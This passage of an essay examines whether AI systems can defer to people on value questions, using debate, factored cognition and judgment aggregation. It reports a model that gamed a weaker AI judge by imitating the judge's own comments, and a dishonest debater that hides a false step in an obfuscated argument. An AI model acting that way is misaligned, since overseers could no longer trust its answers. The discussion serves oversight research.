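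A summary can be neutral in a weaker sense if the writer selects what the resident would find relevant rather than what serves some other end. The two kinds of selection can produce the same summary, but they respond differently to changes. If the resident came to care about a row of trees, a writer selecting for relevance would add the trees. If a construction firm began to pay the writer's employer, the same writer would change nothing. A writer selecting for the employer's benefit would leave out the trees and revise the summary to suit the firm. An auditor can't easily test a human official this way, but can run an AI system twice on the same question, changing only which design the system would gain from, and compare the summaries.

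Tracking relevance requires a model of the resident's values before she has answered. Writing the summary takes less knowledge of her values than making the choice, so a system might be able to do the first but not the second. Suppose its estimate of each of the six weights could be off by as much as 0.4. It could still identify the three largest, because a weight of 4 would come out as at least 3.6 and a weight of 3 as at most 3.4. But the six errors could add up to 2.4, so it could not tell whether the total of −1 was really above or below zero, and it would still have to ask her.

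The problem is more serious when the model lacks a consideration entirely, such as her attachment to the plane trees her father planted. She then answers without thinking of the trees, and nothing in her answer indicates that the system should add them next time.

### Opposing summaries and debate

Another approach is to have one AI system write the case for the proposal and a second write the case against it. Each has a reason to include what the other would omit. If both give their three best points, the resident sees all six considerations and rejects the proposal, as she should.

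Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, tested a version of this with 192 participants. The questions were difficult, each with two possible answers, and GPT-4 was known to get 75 percent of them right. The researchers told participants only that the model was correct most of the time. Half read the model's arguments for both answers before talking to it freely, and the rest went straight to the conversation. Reading both sides gave no overall advantage. It did make participants more accurate on the questions the model got wrong, although this finding was exploratory. People most need a safeguard on those questions, but a reader can't know which they are.

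Debate, unlike a pair of opposing summaries, lets each side read and rebut what the other has said. Two AI systems argue opposite sides over several rounds, and a judge then decides who is right. Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed it in 2018 as a way for people to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. When developers use debate for training, the judge's decision also determines the debaters' rewards. The method relies on the premise that it is harder to lie convincingly than to refute a lie. It could similarly help with omissions, because if one debater leaves out the loss of the night service, the other gains by bringing it up. In more elaborate versions the debaters keep splitting a disputed claim into smaller ones, but in the basic procedure they argue about the whole question.

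Someone still has to decide how long the debate lasts. Suppose that in each round, each debater raises its strongest remaining consideration about the transit proposal. The running total is +1 after the first round, 0 after the second and −1 after the third. The resident would accept the proposal if the debate ended after one round and reject it if it ended after three.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tried the basic procedure with human judges in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. They wrote pairs of statements, one true and one false, about scientific and technological developments that most people know little about. One pair was about US policy on supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s. The judges were not experts and were told not to look anything up. They picked the statement they thought was true, read a three-round debate in which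 two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each defended one of the statements, and then picked again.

Of the 92 judges, 41.3 percent were right before the debate and 57.6 percent afterwards. About 21 percent switched from the false statement to the true one, and about 4 percent switched the other way. Among judges who started with a false belief about the general topic, accuracy rose from 20 to 44 percent, so much of the improvement came from correcting mistakes they already held. The final score of 53 correct answers out of 92 is still not high, and with a sample of that size we can't rule out that people in general would do no better than chance after such a debate.

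Carro and colleagues chose questions with correct answers. They point out that people tend to have stronger prior beliefs about politically divisive topics, but these topics often have no agreed answer to score a judge against. An experiment on them could show that a debate changed people's minds without showing that they judged any better. A debate about transit would also include matters of fact, such as whether design A ends the night service, and the results give some reason to expect debate to help with those. The results provide no evidence about whether debate would help the resident decide how much the night service should count.

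In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to solve mathematics problems, with a weaker AI judge deciding whether each solution was correct. When the model argued alone, it learned to win the judge's approval for wrong answers, for instance by inserting comments that looked like the judge's own. When the researchers also trained it to play a critic who attacked the solutions, the judge stayed reliable for much longer, and the model's best accuracy was about two percentage points higher. But they warn that tasks involving value judgments "may behave differently". Without an objective truth to refer to, an AI judge may find it much harder to tell a sound argument from one that is merely persuasive or flattering.

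Kenton and colleagues' experiments also had problems in mathematics, where the truth is clear. In early runs without a word limit, the critic wrote longer and longer attacks and won almost every time, because the judge favored length. Limits of up to 150 words stopped this, but Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that they can also prevent a critic from explaining a subtle error. Such a limit shortens the question too, so whoever sets it partly controls what the judge can consider.

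### Several summaries and the right to ask

The resident could also read several independent summaries and give a verdict only if she reaches the same one from each. With the original six weights, three random summaries of three considerations each would lead to the same verdict only a quarter of the time, so she would usually notice that something was wrong. But the question is so close that even when all three verdicts agreed, half the time they would be to accept the proposal, which is wrong.

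The check works better when one side is far ahead. If each of the three drawbacks counts only −1, so that the full sum is +7, then 16 of the 20 possible summaries lead her to accept the proposal, three leave her undecided, and only the one that lists all three drawbacks leads her to reject it. A writer who wanted a rejection could still send her that one. But if a second writer picked three considerations at random, 80 percent of the time the new summary would lead her to accept, and she would notice the conflict. So whoever shortens the question can decide even a lopsided one if nobody else may write a summary, but that power is mostly limited to close questions when others may write one too.

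The second writer must also be independent, because two summaries by the same AI model, or from the same city records, may leave out the same things. Carro and colleagues found a related problem among language models used as judges. When the judges were all copies of one model and most had been given the same false belief, a majority vote did not correct the error, and seven judges did no better than three. Discussion raised the accuracy of seven-judge panels from 58 to 64 percent when the judges came from a mix of models and had different assigned personas, but it did not help seven copies of the same model. The experiment can't separate the effect of mixing models from that of the personas.

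Finally, the resident could have a right to ask what was left out. If she sees the considerations worth +5, +3 and −4, the total is +4 and she leans toward accepting. If she asks for the strongest remaining drawback, the total falls to 0, and if she asks for another it falls to −3, so she reaches the right verdict after two questions. But she has to ask what else counts on both sides, because asking about only one side can mislead her. If the missing advantage had been worth +4 instead of +2, the full sum would have been +1, and the same two questions would have led her to reject a proposal she should accept.

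It also matters who answers people's questions. In a comparison by Carro and colleagues, a single AI advocate argued for one of the two statements, and 80 participants could question it. Their average confidence rose from 57 to 73 on a 100-point scale, while their accuracy went from 51 to 49 percent. In a study by Recchia and colleagues, participants could search online to check a model's answers, and they became more confident in those answers even when the answers were wrong. So people who have asked questions or done research may feel more certain without judging any better.

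Both experiments used factual questions to which the participants could contribute little. Recchia and colleagues also reanalyzed an earlier, more encouraging study and found that its participants had probably done well partly because they knew things the model didn't. A resident facing a value question may have the same kind of advantage, since she knows things about what matters to her that the system doesn't. But she can't apply that knowledge to a fact she has never encountered, and she won't ask about the hospital cleaners if she doesn't know the night service is at stake. The system could therefore attach a list of the subjects it left out, with a few words for each, since "night service" would be enough to let her ask.

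## Can a large value question be split into questions small enough for people?

Factoring keeps the whole question, where a summary would shorten it, and divides it into small parts that many people, or one person over many sittings, can weigh. If this works for values, the limit in step 3 matters much less. A resident who can't weigh a whole transit network at once could still rule on it piece by piece, alone or with others.

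Ought, a research organization that looked for ways to use machine learning in deliberation, calls this factored cognition. Ought's *Factored Cognition* explains it with a thought experiment. You have 15 minutes and a computer to answer a difficult question, and you can hand up to 100 tasks to copies of yourself. Each copy also gets 15 minutes, but from your point of view it finishes instantly. If each copy had 100 copies of its own, the 10,100 copies would together do more than 2,500 hours of work. Nobody would work for longer than 15 minutes, and most of the copies would not know the original question.

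### The transit question in pieces

Christiano and colleagues show how someone might split the choice between two transit designs. They start with three questions: which design is more useful, which costs less in total, and what risks or problems each has. They then divide usefulness and cost further, into seven questions and then seventeen. The table lists the seven, the smaller questions under each, and where values come in.

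| Question | Smaller questions | Where values come in |
|---|---|---|
| Usefulness: whose needs does each design serve well or badly? | Which routes and riders does it affect? How does it do on what matters most to them? | What matters most to each group |
| Usefulness: how many people will ride? | Current use and trends; capacity at bottlenecks | Hardly at all |
| Usefulness: how well will it run? | Breakdowns and delays; speeds and waiting times; the cost of the last mile | Hardly at all |
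| Cost: what does it cost besides money? | Landscape and use of space; disruption from building; social consequences | Which effects are important enough to include |
| Cost: what will construction cost? | Comparable projects; how this one differs | Hardly at all |
| Cost: what will maintenance cost? | Types of maintenance; comparable projects | Hardly at all |
| Cost: how do costs now compare with costs later? | Interest rates; returns on other uses of the money; preference for sooner over later | How much less a distant cost matters |

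Whoever combines the answers has to make value judgments. As the last column shows, so do the people who answer some of the smaller questions, including some that look like requests for facts. For example, someone who lists "the most important effects on the landscape" has to decide which effects are important.

### Training a system on split questions

Christiano and colleagues use such trees in a training method called iterated amplification. A person receives a question, asks copies of an AI system subquestions one after another, and uses their replies to write an answer. Developers then train the system to produce the person's answer by itself.

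At first the system answers at random, so the person can answer only questions easy enough to handle alone. The system learns those answers. Copies of the system can then help the person answer slightly harder questions, and the system learns those answers too. If all goes well, after many rounds the system's answers approximate those an enormous team of copies of that person would give.

The person does less and less of the work because developers, to save effort, train another model to imitate how the person splits questions and combines answers, and use it to produce most of the training data. The finished system no longer uses the tree and may reach its answers in a completely different way. Under step 1 of the argument for the claim, such a system doesn't defer to the resident when it chooses a transit design, because it acts on a prediction of what people like her would say. To defer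 to residents, a city would have to use the tree itself and send its value questions to real people.

Experiments by Christiano and colleagues give little indication of how well people could split a value question. They trained a system on five computational tasks, such as finding the shortest route through a network of 64 points. The system learned almost as quickly as one that trained on correct answers, and it needed tens of thousands of examples of how to split a problem instead of tens of millions of solved problems. But a hand-written program did the splitting, and they write that the results "don't shed any light on whether humans can decompose interesting real world tasks".

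### The case for splitting

The tree is appealing for a value question mainly because it separates most of the facts from the values. Residents' values hardly matter in four of the table's seven rows, and an AI system could do the work there. The resident could then spend her afternoon on a question such as how much less a cost matters if it falls on the city in thirty years. Different questions can also go to different people. Someone who cleans the hospital at night is a better judge of what matters to night riders than a council member who drives.

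Splitting also makes a long argument easier to check. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI system that proposes a large change to a computer program while a second system looks for flaws. The second system claims that one function returns a wrong value. The two trace their disagreement to a single call to a software library, and then to which version of the library is in use. A human judge can look that up without understanding the rest of the code. Similarly, a dispute over whether design A is cheaper might depend on one line of a timetable, which shows that the last train leaves at eleven.

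### What reaches the person at the top

Suppose someone near the bottom of the tree finds that design A would leave the hospital's night cleaners without a way home. The person who compares how well the designs serve different groups has a dozen findings like this and reports that B does somewhat better. The person who compares overall usefulness adds the forecasts for ridership and delays, which favor A, and reports that the designs are about equal. The resident at the top reads that they are about equally useful and that A costs a fifth less, so she picks A.

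Everyone below her did the job properly, but the answers that reach her still leave out the night service. Factoring therefore does not avoid compression, because each answer that someone passes up the tree compresses everything beneath it. The resident's verdict is safe only if all of these compressions are faithful. She has an advantage over the reader of a fixed summary, because she chooses her subquestions one at a time and can ask whether anyone would be much worse off under A.

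Someone also has to combine the answers. *Intuition*, an essay in a series on factored cognition, points out that these schemes always contain a step that nobody can split, in which a person solves the problem using the answers to the subquestions. The resident could turn part of this step into a new question, such as how much weight cost should have against usefulness, and have others split that, but then someone has to combine their answers. The scheme can still work if this step is small enough for one person. Three answers about usefulness, cost and risk are within the limit that Halford and his colleagues found, even if each affects how much the others matter.

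People's intuitions are harder to fit into a tree of smaller questions. The essay quotes the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah on the mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan. Ramanujan explained that he had asked himself what the answer to a hard problem should look like, decided on a continued fraction, and then asked himself which one. Shah says this does not sound very decomposable.

The essay answers that intuition is not a special kind of thinking. People are unaware of most of the steps their brains take even when they catch a ball or multiply eight by five, and they speak of intuition only when they can't explain an impressive result. If so, the difficulty is more general, because all thinking relies on steps that a person can't divide. People acquire the most useful of these steps through years of experience, so a tree of people who work for 15 minutes each can use the abilities its members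 already have but can't develop many new ones.

The same goes for judgments of value. Someone who has lived by the old market for forty years may feel at once that an elevated track would ruin it, without being able to list what would be lost. Separate questions about noise and shade won't bring out that judgment, but she can give it if the tree includes a question about whether the track would ruin the market and that question goes to her. The tree can't make use of an intuition about the whole network, such as a planner might have after a year with both designs.

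### Do people split hard problems well?

Skeptics doubt that large value questions can be split this way, and they point to ordinary companies. Even well-meaning colleagues spend much of their time explaining things to one another, because the best solution to a problem in one person's part of a project is often a change in someone else's. If a tunnel is too expensive, the answer may be to move a station, and only someone who knows about both the ground and the riders is likely to think of it. Assembly lines show that people can divide some kinds of work very well, but a method that splits questions repeatedly needs nearly all of the pieces to divide well, because a single piece that doesn't can spoil the result.

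Defenders reply that a team of AI copies would avoid some of a company's problems. Christiano and colleagues argue that nobody would have to manage politics or conflicting preferences, since developers would train every copy only to solve the problem in front of it. The copies could work one after another when a task can't be done in parallel. They also wouldn't have to be efficient, because developers would have something to train on even if ten copies together did only 10 percent better than one. Designers could also work out a careful procedure once and give it to every copy, while a company has to teach it to each employee. The skeptics answer that even in small firms whose members share a goal, people have trouble coordinating because they lack information about one another's work.

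These replies help less with deference. They are about copies of an AI system, but in deference people have to answer the value questions, and a city's residents are neither identical nor trained for a single purpose. The standard is also higher, because a training method that will run many more rounds only has to do slightly better than one copy, while a ruling on the transit network has to match the verdict the resident would reach if she understood the whole.

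### An experiment with judges who saw one step each

*Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (Ought, 2020) tested whether people who each see a small part of the material can reach the same verdict as someone who knows all of it. An expert read a full Roger Ebert film review and wrote a claim about it that was either very likely true or very likely false, such as that the film takes a progressive stance on gender relations. The expert then built a small tree of supporting claims, each with quotations from the review. A second expert, who had also read the review, added quotations that counted against each step of the argument.

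Each judge saw only one step. Some read a few quotations and estimated how likely the quotations were to support a subclaim. Others assumed the subclaims were true and estimated how likely the main claim was. The procedure accepted the main claim only if the judges' combined estimates were high enough at every step. Ought then compared the outcome with the expert's view of the full review.

The analysis covered 49 trees, 24 with true claims and 25 with false ones, and 2,722 judgments. Judges who saw only the main claim did no better than chance. With full trees, which averaged 4.2 steps, the procedure accepted 10 of the 24 true claims and 1 of the 25 false ones. It was correct on about 69 percent of the trees, compared with about 51 percent if it had rejected every claim.

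This figure is probably too favorable, because Ought chose the cutoffs for accepting a step after seeing the data. Two other choices of cutoffs gave 59 and 55 percent. Judges also disagreed widely about the same steps. Simpler trees with quotations but no subclaims reached 65 percent, and Ought says its results don't show whether the two kinds of tree really differ. The experiment is some evidence that people can judge an argument from excerpts, but not that dividing the argument further helps them.

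The errors show what splitting loses. One false claim was that a film was about high-school activists. In the supporting quotations, the reviewer called the characters "rich kids" and "slumming brats", and a judge who saw only these could easily think of teenagers. The reviewer meant immature people in their twenties, but the evidence for this was scattered over the whole review, so no short quotation could correct the impression. In another review, a long paragraph about the humiliations of a character named Ruth made it clear that the critic liked the film, but no single sentence in it gave much sign of this.

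Ought studied the errors using more lenient cutoffs. With these, the procedure accepted nine false claims and rejected twelve true ones. Judges had overlooked missing evidence in eight of the nine false claims, and a single step was still too complex in eight of the nine. Ought suggested larger trees with simpler steps, and rebuttals that could explain a flaw instead of only quoting the review.

Ought lists further limits. Someone who worked for Ought wrote each claim and built its tree, with instructions to choose claims that suited trees of this size. The claims were close to the text, so the results may not apply to arguments that need more inference. Many judges saw more than one step of the same tree, although Ought discarded judgments from people who said this had influenced them. The claims were also about what a critic had written, so nobody had to judge whether a film was good.

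### What came after

Ought planned more experiments of this kind. *Update on Ought's experiments on factored evaluation of arguments* (Evans, 2020) announced the results. In a later comment on the announcement, the researcher Wei Dai said the results did not seem very conclusive and asked what had happened to the follow-ups. Ought's list of its work on factored cognition contains no later experiment with human judges. The newest entries, from September 2022, are a programming library and a tutorial for dividing tasks among calls to a language model.

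In 2021, Jeff Wu and colleagues at OpenAI trained a version of GPT-3 to summarize entire books by splitting the task into parts. The model summarized short passages, then summarized those summaries, and continued until only one remained. A person rating a summary at any level could compare it with the passage or summaries it was based on and didn't have to read the book. About 5 percent of the books got a summary as good as the average human-written one, but the model's summaries often left out important details or missed the broader context.

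A passage may matter only because of something that happens two hundred pages later, and someone who sees only the passage has no reason to keep it. Current language models can process a whole book at once, so they no longer need to work in pieces. The method is still relevant to people who have to check the models' work, because people can't read any faster than they could in 2021.

More recent work mostly concerns AI systems that check one another. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) cites large-scale training for mathematics in which one model criticizes a proof and another criticizes the criticism. Mathematics has right answers, so this example also doesn't show what happens when the pieces are questions of value.

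### How errors add up over many steps

A tree with many steps has many places to go wrong. Suppose an answer depends on 100 steps, that each step is right 99 percent of the time regardless of the others, and that the answer is right only if all of them are. The chance of this is

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37.

To raise it to 90 percent, each step would have to be right about 99.9 percent of the time. For the seventeen smallest questions in the transit tree, the chance that all the answers are right is 84 percent if people get each one right 99 percent of the time, and 17 percent if they get each one right 90 percent of the time. (For a value question, the right answer has to mean the one a person would give if she fully understood her piece.)

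The same arithmetic may partly explain why Ought's procedure rejected true claims. Suppose judges approve nine out of ten sound steps. If a tree has four steps and all of them must pass, the procedure will accept only 66 percent of true claims.

Asking several people helps a great deal when their mistakes are independent. If three people answer each of the 100 questions and the majority decides, the chance that every step is right rises from 37 to 97 percent. But asking more people doesn't correct a mistake that most of them make for the same reason. Most readers of the "rich kids" quotation might think of teenagers, for example, and asking a hundred of them would only make the wrong answer look more certain.

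A single error also matters less in the transit tree than the formula assumes. A slight error in the maintenance cost will rarely change which design comes out better. The 37 percent figure applies only when every step is essential, as in a mathematical proof. So whether a large tree can be trusted depends heavily on how much one wrong small answer changes the final answer.

### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

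An AI system can also hide a false step among a large number of steps. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes a procedure called debate. In some versions, one system splits its claim into smaller claims and its opponent chooses which to challenge. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes a risk in these versions, the obfuscated arguments problem. A dishonest debater can split a claim so that both debaters know one of the pieces is false, but neither can find out which.

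Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with large numbers. Suppose a debater claims that a number is prime when it is the product of two enormous primes. A quick test shows that the number has factors, but no known method finds them in a reasonable time. The debater divides all the smaller numbers into ranges and claims that each range contains no factor. At least one of these claims must be false. The opponent has to pick a range that contains a factor, and then the part of that range where the factor lies, and will almost certainly miss.

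Something similar could happen with a transit plan. To argue that design A leaves nobody much worse off, a system might divide the city into thousands of small groups and claim that each one is fine. Its opponent may have good general evidence that somebody will lose badly, such as the experience of other cities, but be unable to name the group. The judge then hears only that there is a flaw somewhere, and a dishonest opponent could say the same about a sound argument.

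The judge can't avoid this problem by asking for the complete argument. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that an argument short enough for AI systems to follow can become far too long to write out when every step has to be simple enough for a person. Debaters split the argument so that the judge only has to follow one path through it, but they may not know which path leads to the flaw.

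### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose a procedure in which the opponent doesn't have to find the flaw. One system, the prover, splits a claim into smaller ones. The other, the estimator, gives the probability that each is true. The prover then picks a smaller claim whose probability it disputes and says whether that probability is too high or too low. They repeat these steps on that claim until they reach one that a person can judge directly.

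Suppose a dishonest prover splits a claim into ten pieces, one of which is false, and neither system can tell which. The estimator gives each piece a 10 percent chance of being false. Whichever piece the prover picks is probably true, so the estimate is off by only ten percentage points. If the prover splits that piece in the same way, the next estimate is off by about one percentage point. The prover's score is proportional to the errors it correctly points out, so it gains very little by hiding a flaw from both systems.

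An honest prover does better because it has the answers. An estimator that gives a false probability must either keep to it until a person's judgment contradicts it or change its position along the way, and the prover gains points when either happens. More points are available in each round, so one late success outweighs earlier losses.

The guarantee for honest provers has two main conditions. The prover must be able to answer every question in its own tree, and the tree must be stable. Roughly, a split is stable with parameter ρ if small errors in the pieces can't cause an error in the whole that is more than ρ times as large. If each piece has at most a probability ε of being wrong, then

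probability that the combined answer is wrong ≤ ρε.

Stability is needed only to accept true claims, because an honest estimator can still defeat a false argument when the tree is unstable, but may also defeat a true one. The guarantee holds on average over many questions, not for each one. The estimator's work grows exponentially with the number of pieces in each split, so each split must have few pieces. The first version of the paper, from 2025, defined stability in a way that made its main theorem wrong. Three of the co-authors found the error and corrected it in the July 2026 version.

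Li and colleagues have since designed a simpler procedure for the same kind of problem, with a guarantee that holds for every question. Their example is a claim that most of 99 published papers support some assumption. If a debater says that 66 do and the claim is false, the debater must be wrong about at least 17 of the 66. An opponent who checks one of the 66 at random will find an error about a quarter of the time, so ρ is about 4. If the debater says that only 50 papers support the assumption, a single error would overturn the majority, and the opponent might have to check all 50. Under the procedure's rules, the opponent can win by showing that an argument is this sensitive to error.

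With ρ = 4 and three levels of splitting, one run of the procedure has at least a 1 in 64 chance of catching a false claim, and about 190 runs raise that to 95 percent. When every piece is essential, ρ equals the number of pieces. With 99 pieces at each of three levels, the guaranteed chance for one run falls to about one in a million, so splitting saves nothing over checking everything. Li and colleagues prove that no other procedure that uses human judgment only by asking people questions can do substantially better on these trees.

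### Does any of this apply without a correct answer?

The theory assumes that people give a definite yes or no to each of the smallest questions. It also assumes that everyone agrees beforehand on a rule for combining the answers, and that this rule gives the right result whenever the answers are right. For values, this last assumption is in doubt. A city using the procedure on its transit question would have to settle how cost, usefulness and risk combine before the debate began. The debate could then establish whether design A satisfies the rule, but the city would already have made the most important value judgment when it chose the rule.

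Of the experiments, book summarizing is the most like a value question, because a novel has no single correct summary and raters had to decide what was important. The low share of good summaries is therefore discouraging, although a better model might have produced more of them with the same method.

Instability may do less harm in some value questions than in a proof. If one small error would reverse the resident's choice because the designs are nearly tied, she loses little by her own standards when she gets the worse one. But when people treat something as a right, the answer to a split question is easily reversed, and mistakes are serious. If the resident rejects any design that leaves a group of workers without a way home, her approval depends on every group having one, so a single wrong answer can reverse it, and the cleaners may lose their jobs as a result.

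## When do small value judgments add up to the judgment of the whole?

Even if everyone who answers a small question understands it and answers without error, the combined result can be one that none of them would choose. Suppose a city could run a rail line to an area of open land on its edge, and could also build housing there. A resident likes to walk on the land. The line alone would cut through it and carry almost nobody, and housing alone would cover it with homes that are hard to get to. If the city built both, people could live there and travel to work. She values the four outcomes as follows:

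| | With housing | Without housing |
|---|---|---|
| With the line | 10 | 3 |
| Without the line | 2 | 6 |

An AI system asks her about each project on the assumption that the city won't build the other. She says no to the line because it would take her from 6 to 3, and no to the housing because it would take her from 6 to 2. Neither answer is a mistake, but the city builds nothing and she gets 6, when she would have had 10 if it had built both.

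If the system had told her to assume that the other project would go ahead, she would have said yes twice. If it tells her nothing, she has to guess. Let p be the chance, in her view, that the city builds the other project. The line is worth 8 to her if there is housing and −3 if there isn't, so on average it is worth

8p − 3(1 − p) = 11p − 3.

She favors the line when p is above 27 percent and, by the same reasoning, the housing when p is above 36 percent. If she puts the chance at 30 percent in both cases, she approves the line and rejects the housing, and gets 3, which is worse than if the city had built nothing. Her answers depend on her forecast of the city's plans as well as on her values, and the system can't separate the two from a yes or a no.

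### What separability requires

Values are separable when the worth of one part does not depend on how the other parts turn out. If xᵢ is what happens with part i, the worth of the whole is then a sum:

V(x₁, …, xₙ) = v₁(x₁) + … + vₙ(xₙ).

For the small judgments to add up in the example, the line would have to be worth the same with and without the housing. It is worth 8 in one case and −3 in the other. The difference of 11 is an interaction of the kind that Halford and his colleagues asked people to read from graphs.

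A weaker condition is enough if the system needs only a yes or a no on each part. Lang and Xia (2009), in *Sequential composition of voting rules in multi-issue domains*, define it as preferential independence. Let a and b be two possible outcomes for one part, and let y and z be any two ways the rest could turn out. The part is independent of the rest if

(a, y) is better than (b, y) exactly when (a, z) is better than (b, z).

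If this holds for every part, answering each part separately produces the best whole. Starting from any other combination, we can switch the parts one at a time to the answers she prefers, and every switch is an improvement. But the transit designs from earlier differ in several ways at once. If design A does better on cost and design B does better on reach, someone has to compare how large the two advantages are, and the system then has to add up the values of the parts.

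The economist Gérard Debreu showed in 1960 when such a sum exists for quantities that vary continuously, such as minutes and money. Roughly, if at least three parts matter to a person, and her preferences about any group of them don't depend on the rest, then each part can be scored so that the totals rank every option as she does. Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa built a practical method on this idea in their 1976 textbook *Decisions with Multiple Objectives*. To check the condition, an analyst might ask the resident how much farther she would walk for a more frequent train, then change a third thing, such as whether the streets are lit, and ask again. If her answer changes, separate scores for the three can't simply be added to give her ranking.

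This condition is demanding. *How Should Voting on Related Propositions Be Conducted?*, by Brams, Kilgour and Zwicker, counts how many rankings meet even the weaker version. Two yes-or-no questions have four possible results, which can be ranked in 24 ways, and 8 of those rankings are independent. With three questions, 384 of the 40,320 rankings are independent, or less than 1 percent. People don't pick their rankings at random, so these counts are weak evidence of how common separable values are, but they do show that separability is a special case that a system shouldn't assume without checking.

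There are also ordinary reasons why values fail to separate. Brams and colleagues describe a voter who supports both longer prison sentences and new prisons, but opposes longer sentences without new prisons because the jails are overcrowded. Another voter likes two bond issues about equally but wants only one to pass, because both together would hurt the state's credit rating. *Cost-conscious voters in referendum elections* (Golenbiewski, Hodge and Moats, 2011) shows that, in a mathematical model, voters who care about total cost have nonseparable preferences in all but extreme cases. Anyone who worries about a city's total spending is therefore likely to find that her view of each project depends on which others pass.

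### Separate questions on one ballot

When many people vote on related questions at once, a majority can get what it least wants. In an example from Lang and Xia, five voters decide whether to build a swimming pool and whether to build a tennis court. Two of them want only the pool and two want only the court. For these four, the other facility alone is the second choice and building both is the last. The fifth voter wants both. If everyone votes for the facilities in their favorite outcome, the pool and the court each pass by three votes to two. The town then builds both, which is the worst result for four of the five voters.

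With a third project, the result can be the one every voter likes least. Suppose three voters each want a different pair of the three projects, and all of them think building all three would bankrupt the town. Each project gets two of the three votes, so all three pass. *A Problem with Referendums* (Lacy and Niou, 2000) shows that separate majority votes can choose an outcome that every voter ranks below every alternative. It also reports a less hypothetical case of the general problem, from a vote held on the internet.

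These examples assume that people vote optimistically, as if the other questions will go their way. In laboratory experiments by Grandi, Lang and colleagues, people voting on two related issues did tend to vote optimistically rather than pessimistically. The resident with the rail line would do well if she voted this way and everyone else agreed with her. Optimistic voting is also why the voters who want exactly one facility do badly.

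Brams, Zwicker and Kilgour (1998) show in *The paradox of multiple elections* that the winning combination of answers can be the one that the fewest people voted for. They found that none of about 1.8 million voters in Los Angeles County in 1990 had voted for the winning side on all 28 of that year's propositions. With 268 million possible combinations, this is not very surprising, as they acknowledge. Their results for three related environmental measures are more interesting. Majorities in the county accepted two and rejected the third, a combination that fewer than 6 percent of voters had chosen, while 26 percent had voted for all three and 25 percent against all three.

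A combination that few voters chose may still be a decent compromise. Ballots don't record how voters ranked the outcomes they didn't choose, and someone who wanted all three measures may have been fairly content with two. So the California data show that separate questions can produce a combination almost nobody chose, but they don't show that voters would have rejected it.

### Majorities that accept the reasons but reject the conclusion

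The same kind of failure can happen when people judge whether claims are true. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating sets of judgments*, give an example from the law. A defendant is liable if there was a valid contract and the defendant breached it. Three judges vote as follows:

| | Valid contract? | Breach? | Liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | yes | no | no |
| Judge 2 | no | yes | no |
| Judge 3 | yes | yes | yes |
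| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Each judge is consistent, but the court accepts both premises and rejects the conclusion that follows from them. List and Pettit call this the discursive dilemma. The defendant loses if the court votes on the premises and draws the conclusion from them, but wins if it votes on the conclusion directly.

They prove that the trouble is not specific to majority voting. Suppose a group of two or more people judges at least two basic claims, P and Q, together with "P and Q" and its negation. No procedure for turning their judgments into a group judgment can meet all of these conditions:

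- It works for every combination of consistent and complete individual judgments (universal domain).
- It gives everyone's judgments the same weight (anonymity).
- It treats all claims alike, so that two claims with the same supporters get the same result (systematicity).
- The group's judgments are consistent, include everything that follows from them, and settle every question.

The proof is short for a group like the three judges. P, Q and "not both P and Q" each have exactly two supporters. Anonymity means it doesn't matter which two people support a claim, and systematicity means it doesn't matter which claim they support. The procedure must therefore accept all three claims or reject all three. Accepting all three is a contradiction. If it rejects all three, then rejecting "not both P and Q" commits it to accepting "P and Q", which implies P, a claim it has rejected.

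Any group that judges related questions therefore has to give something up. It can let one person decide, which violates anonymity, or require more than a simple majority. With k questions, a threshold above (k − 1)/k prevents contradictions, but for ten questions more than 90 percent of the group would have to agree on each answer, and many questions would remain open. The problem also disappears if the members can stand in a line so that, on every claim, those who accept it are all on one side of those who reject it. With an odd number of members, the majority then always agrees with the person in the middle, whose judgments are consistent. Discussion may bring a group closer to this pattern, but it isn't guaranteed to.

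A tree of small questions gives up systematicity, because the group votes only on the premises and derives the conclusion from them. The result is consistent as long as the premises are logically independent of one another, but everyone may disagree with the conclusion. In another of List and Pettit's examples, three employees consider giving up a pay rise to pay for a safety device. They agree that this is worthwhile only if the danger is serious, the device works and they can all bear the loss. Each employee doubts a different one of these claims, so all three reject the sacrifice. But each claim passes two to one, so under the tree they would give up the pay rise.

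A procedure that overrules everyone does not let people's judgment settle whether to make the sacrifice. Some would still call this the right result, since a group that has agreed on its reasons should act on them. That is a respectable view of how a court should work, but it is less plausible as a form of deference.

The theorem concerns groups in which everyone judges every question, so it doesn't apply directly when each small question goes to different people, as often happens in factoring. Dietrich and List (2004), in *A Liberal Paradox for Judgment Aggregation*, study groups that give particular members the right to settle particular questions. Under plausible conditions, a group that gives such rights to two or more members must sometimes overrule a judgment that all its members share.

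For example, suppose the traders on Market Street and the traders on Hill Street each have the right to decide whether to close their own street to cars. Everyone agrees that the city should close at most one of the two, but each group thinks it should be its own street, so the city closes both. Dietrich and List note that the conflict doesn't arise if the rights concern unconnected questions, or if people defer to one another or have no view on one another's questions. An AI system could look for unconnected questions before it divides the work, but it can't count on finding them.

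### Small steps to a bad place

A series of choices can cause trouble even when one person makes all of them. In 1990, the philosopher Warren Quinn described someone who agrees to wear a device that sends an electric current through his body. It has 1,001 settings, from 0 (off) to 1,000 (agony). He can't feel the difference between neighboring settings. Once a week he may move up one setting and collect $10,000, but he can never move down.

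Quinn described a self-torturer who gets $10,000 each time he turns up an electric current through his body by an amount too small to feel. Each step looks like a good deal, but if he takes all thousand, he will have ten million dollars and be in so much pain that he would gladly return all the money to go back to 0. A city can do something similar to its night buses. If it adds one minute to the wait every year and saves a little money each time, few riders will object to any single change. After thirty years, a bus that came every 20 minutes comes every 50, and hospital cleaners can't rely on it.

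This differs from the rail example because no set of numbers could describe the self-torturer's preferences. If V(n) is how good setting n is for him, including the money, then

V(1000) − V(0) = [V(1) − V(0)] + [V(2) − V(1)] + … + [V(1000) − V(999)].

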